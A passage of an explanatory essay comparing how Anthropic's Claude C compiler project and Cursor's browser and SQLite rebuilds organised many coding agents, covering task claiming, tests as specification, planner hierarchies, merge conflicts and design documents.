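Carlini specified some parts of the design and let the agents choose their own tasks, with no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with a name like parse_if_statement.txt to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. The agents had no other way to message each other, but they kept progress notes in the repository.

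Agents claimed tasks rather than files, so agents with different tasks could still edit the same code. Carlini says merge conflicts were frequent but that Claude could resolve them. He doesn't say how many there were or compare the team with a single agent on the same budget.

Tests largely determined how the agents divided the job. While many unrelated tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

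Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the program could switch more files to GCC to narrow the search. Agents could then work on bugs in different files. Later, the agents also had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

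The tests and GCC came close to replacing a detailed specification of the compiler's visible behaviour. The agents didn't have to agree in advance on how a C program should behave, because they could check the result. But the tests had to run often enough. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop changes that broke existing code.

The tests were less useful for the compiler's internal design. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini gave one agent the job of combining duplicates. He describes the code as reasonable but well below an expert's standard, and the compiler's output runs less efficiently than GCC's. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, a compiler engineer who was not involved in the project, reviewed it fairly positively and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation".

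### Cursor's web browser

Cursor first tried and then abandoned a similar system for its browser, FastRender. The agents had equal roles and used a shared file to claim work, but they often held locks too long or forgot to release them. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks because none was responsible for the whole project.

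In the final design, a root planner was responsible for the whole project and could give parts of it to subplanners. Workers carried out individual tasks in their own copies of the repository and reported to the planner that had requested the work. They didn't communicate with each other. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. The main run lasted about a week and produced more than a million lines of code.

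Lin told Willison that most commits had no merge conflicts because the planners divided the work into pieces that rarely overlapped. Some agents still edited the same files. Cursor had first used an integrator agent to check and combine everything, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it and let the workers handle conflicts.

Cursor also tolerated small errors, such as an interface change that temporarily broke other code. Earlier, when it required every commit to be correct, one error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady under the looser rule, but he doesn't give a figure. He suggests having an agent make a final round of repairs before release.

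In one clash, some agents were building a JavaScript engine for the browser when another agent needed one to continue. That agent added QuickJS, an existing engine, and planned for the team to replace it later, according to Willison. The project ended up with two components for the same job even though the agent knew about the others' work.

Much of the specification for the browser already existed. Cursor put the official web standards in the repository, and the agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. The Rust compiler caught many mismatches between parts. But the standards didn't specify how fast the browser had to be, which outside libraries the agents could use or how to organise the code.

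Lin says the initial instructions led the first version to settle on an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. The agents also used libraries that he had expected them to write themselves. For a later run, he listed the forbidden libraries, and the agents reorganised the code into many self-contained packages. The repository was badly broken at first, but the agents had it mostly working again within a few days. Cursor therefore learned some of what the specification needed to include by first building the browser without it.

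Yan objects that projects like the browser and the C compiler have a simple success criterion that a program can check, while most real software doesn't. His point is strongest for features that depend on users' preferences, since no existing program can supply the right answer. It may apply much less to a team that is replacing an old system or implementing a published standard.

### Two designs for the same database

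Cursor later used its agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. The agents couldn't see the original code or program, and they didn't know about the test suite Cursor used to score them. They had to rely mainly on the manual because they had no reference program like the one that had helped with the C compiler.

The manual describes SQLite's behaviour in detail, but agents can implement the same behaviour in different ways. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) calls this problem "split-brain design", in which two planners unknowingly build the same concept differently in separate parts of the code. Cursor's new system requires planners to make the design decisions themselves before they delegate, and to ensure that no two branches decide the same question.

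When decisions come up later, agents record them in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a link to its document, and the compiler checks the link. If two planners contradict each other, another agent merges their documents, and the links show which code has to change. An agent can also change central code and leave a comment explaining why. Other agents then get compiler errors wherever their code relies on the old design, find the comment and update their work.

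Cursor compared the new system with its older one on the same task, giving both the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every run of the new system eventually passed all the tests.

The difference in conflicts was much larger in the runs with Grok 4.5. The old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor stopped it in its second hour, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old run also divided its code into 54 packages, including three for SQL, compared with nine packages in the new run. These results suggest that Cursor's earlier report of minimal conflicts in the browser project is less general than it appeared, since the number of conflicts evidently depends on the model, the project or both.

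Lin doesn't isolate the effect of settling design decisions first. Cursor also changed the version-control system, added neutral agents to resolve merge conflicts, split up oversized files and introduced several kinds of review. Any of these could have reduced the conflicts. The smaller number of packages is consistent with planners no longer duplicating each other's designs, but Cursor would have to remove only the rule about settling decisions first to measure how much it helped.
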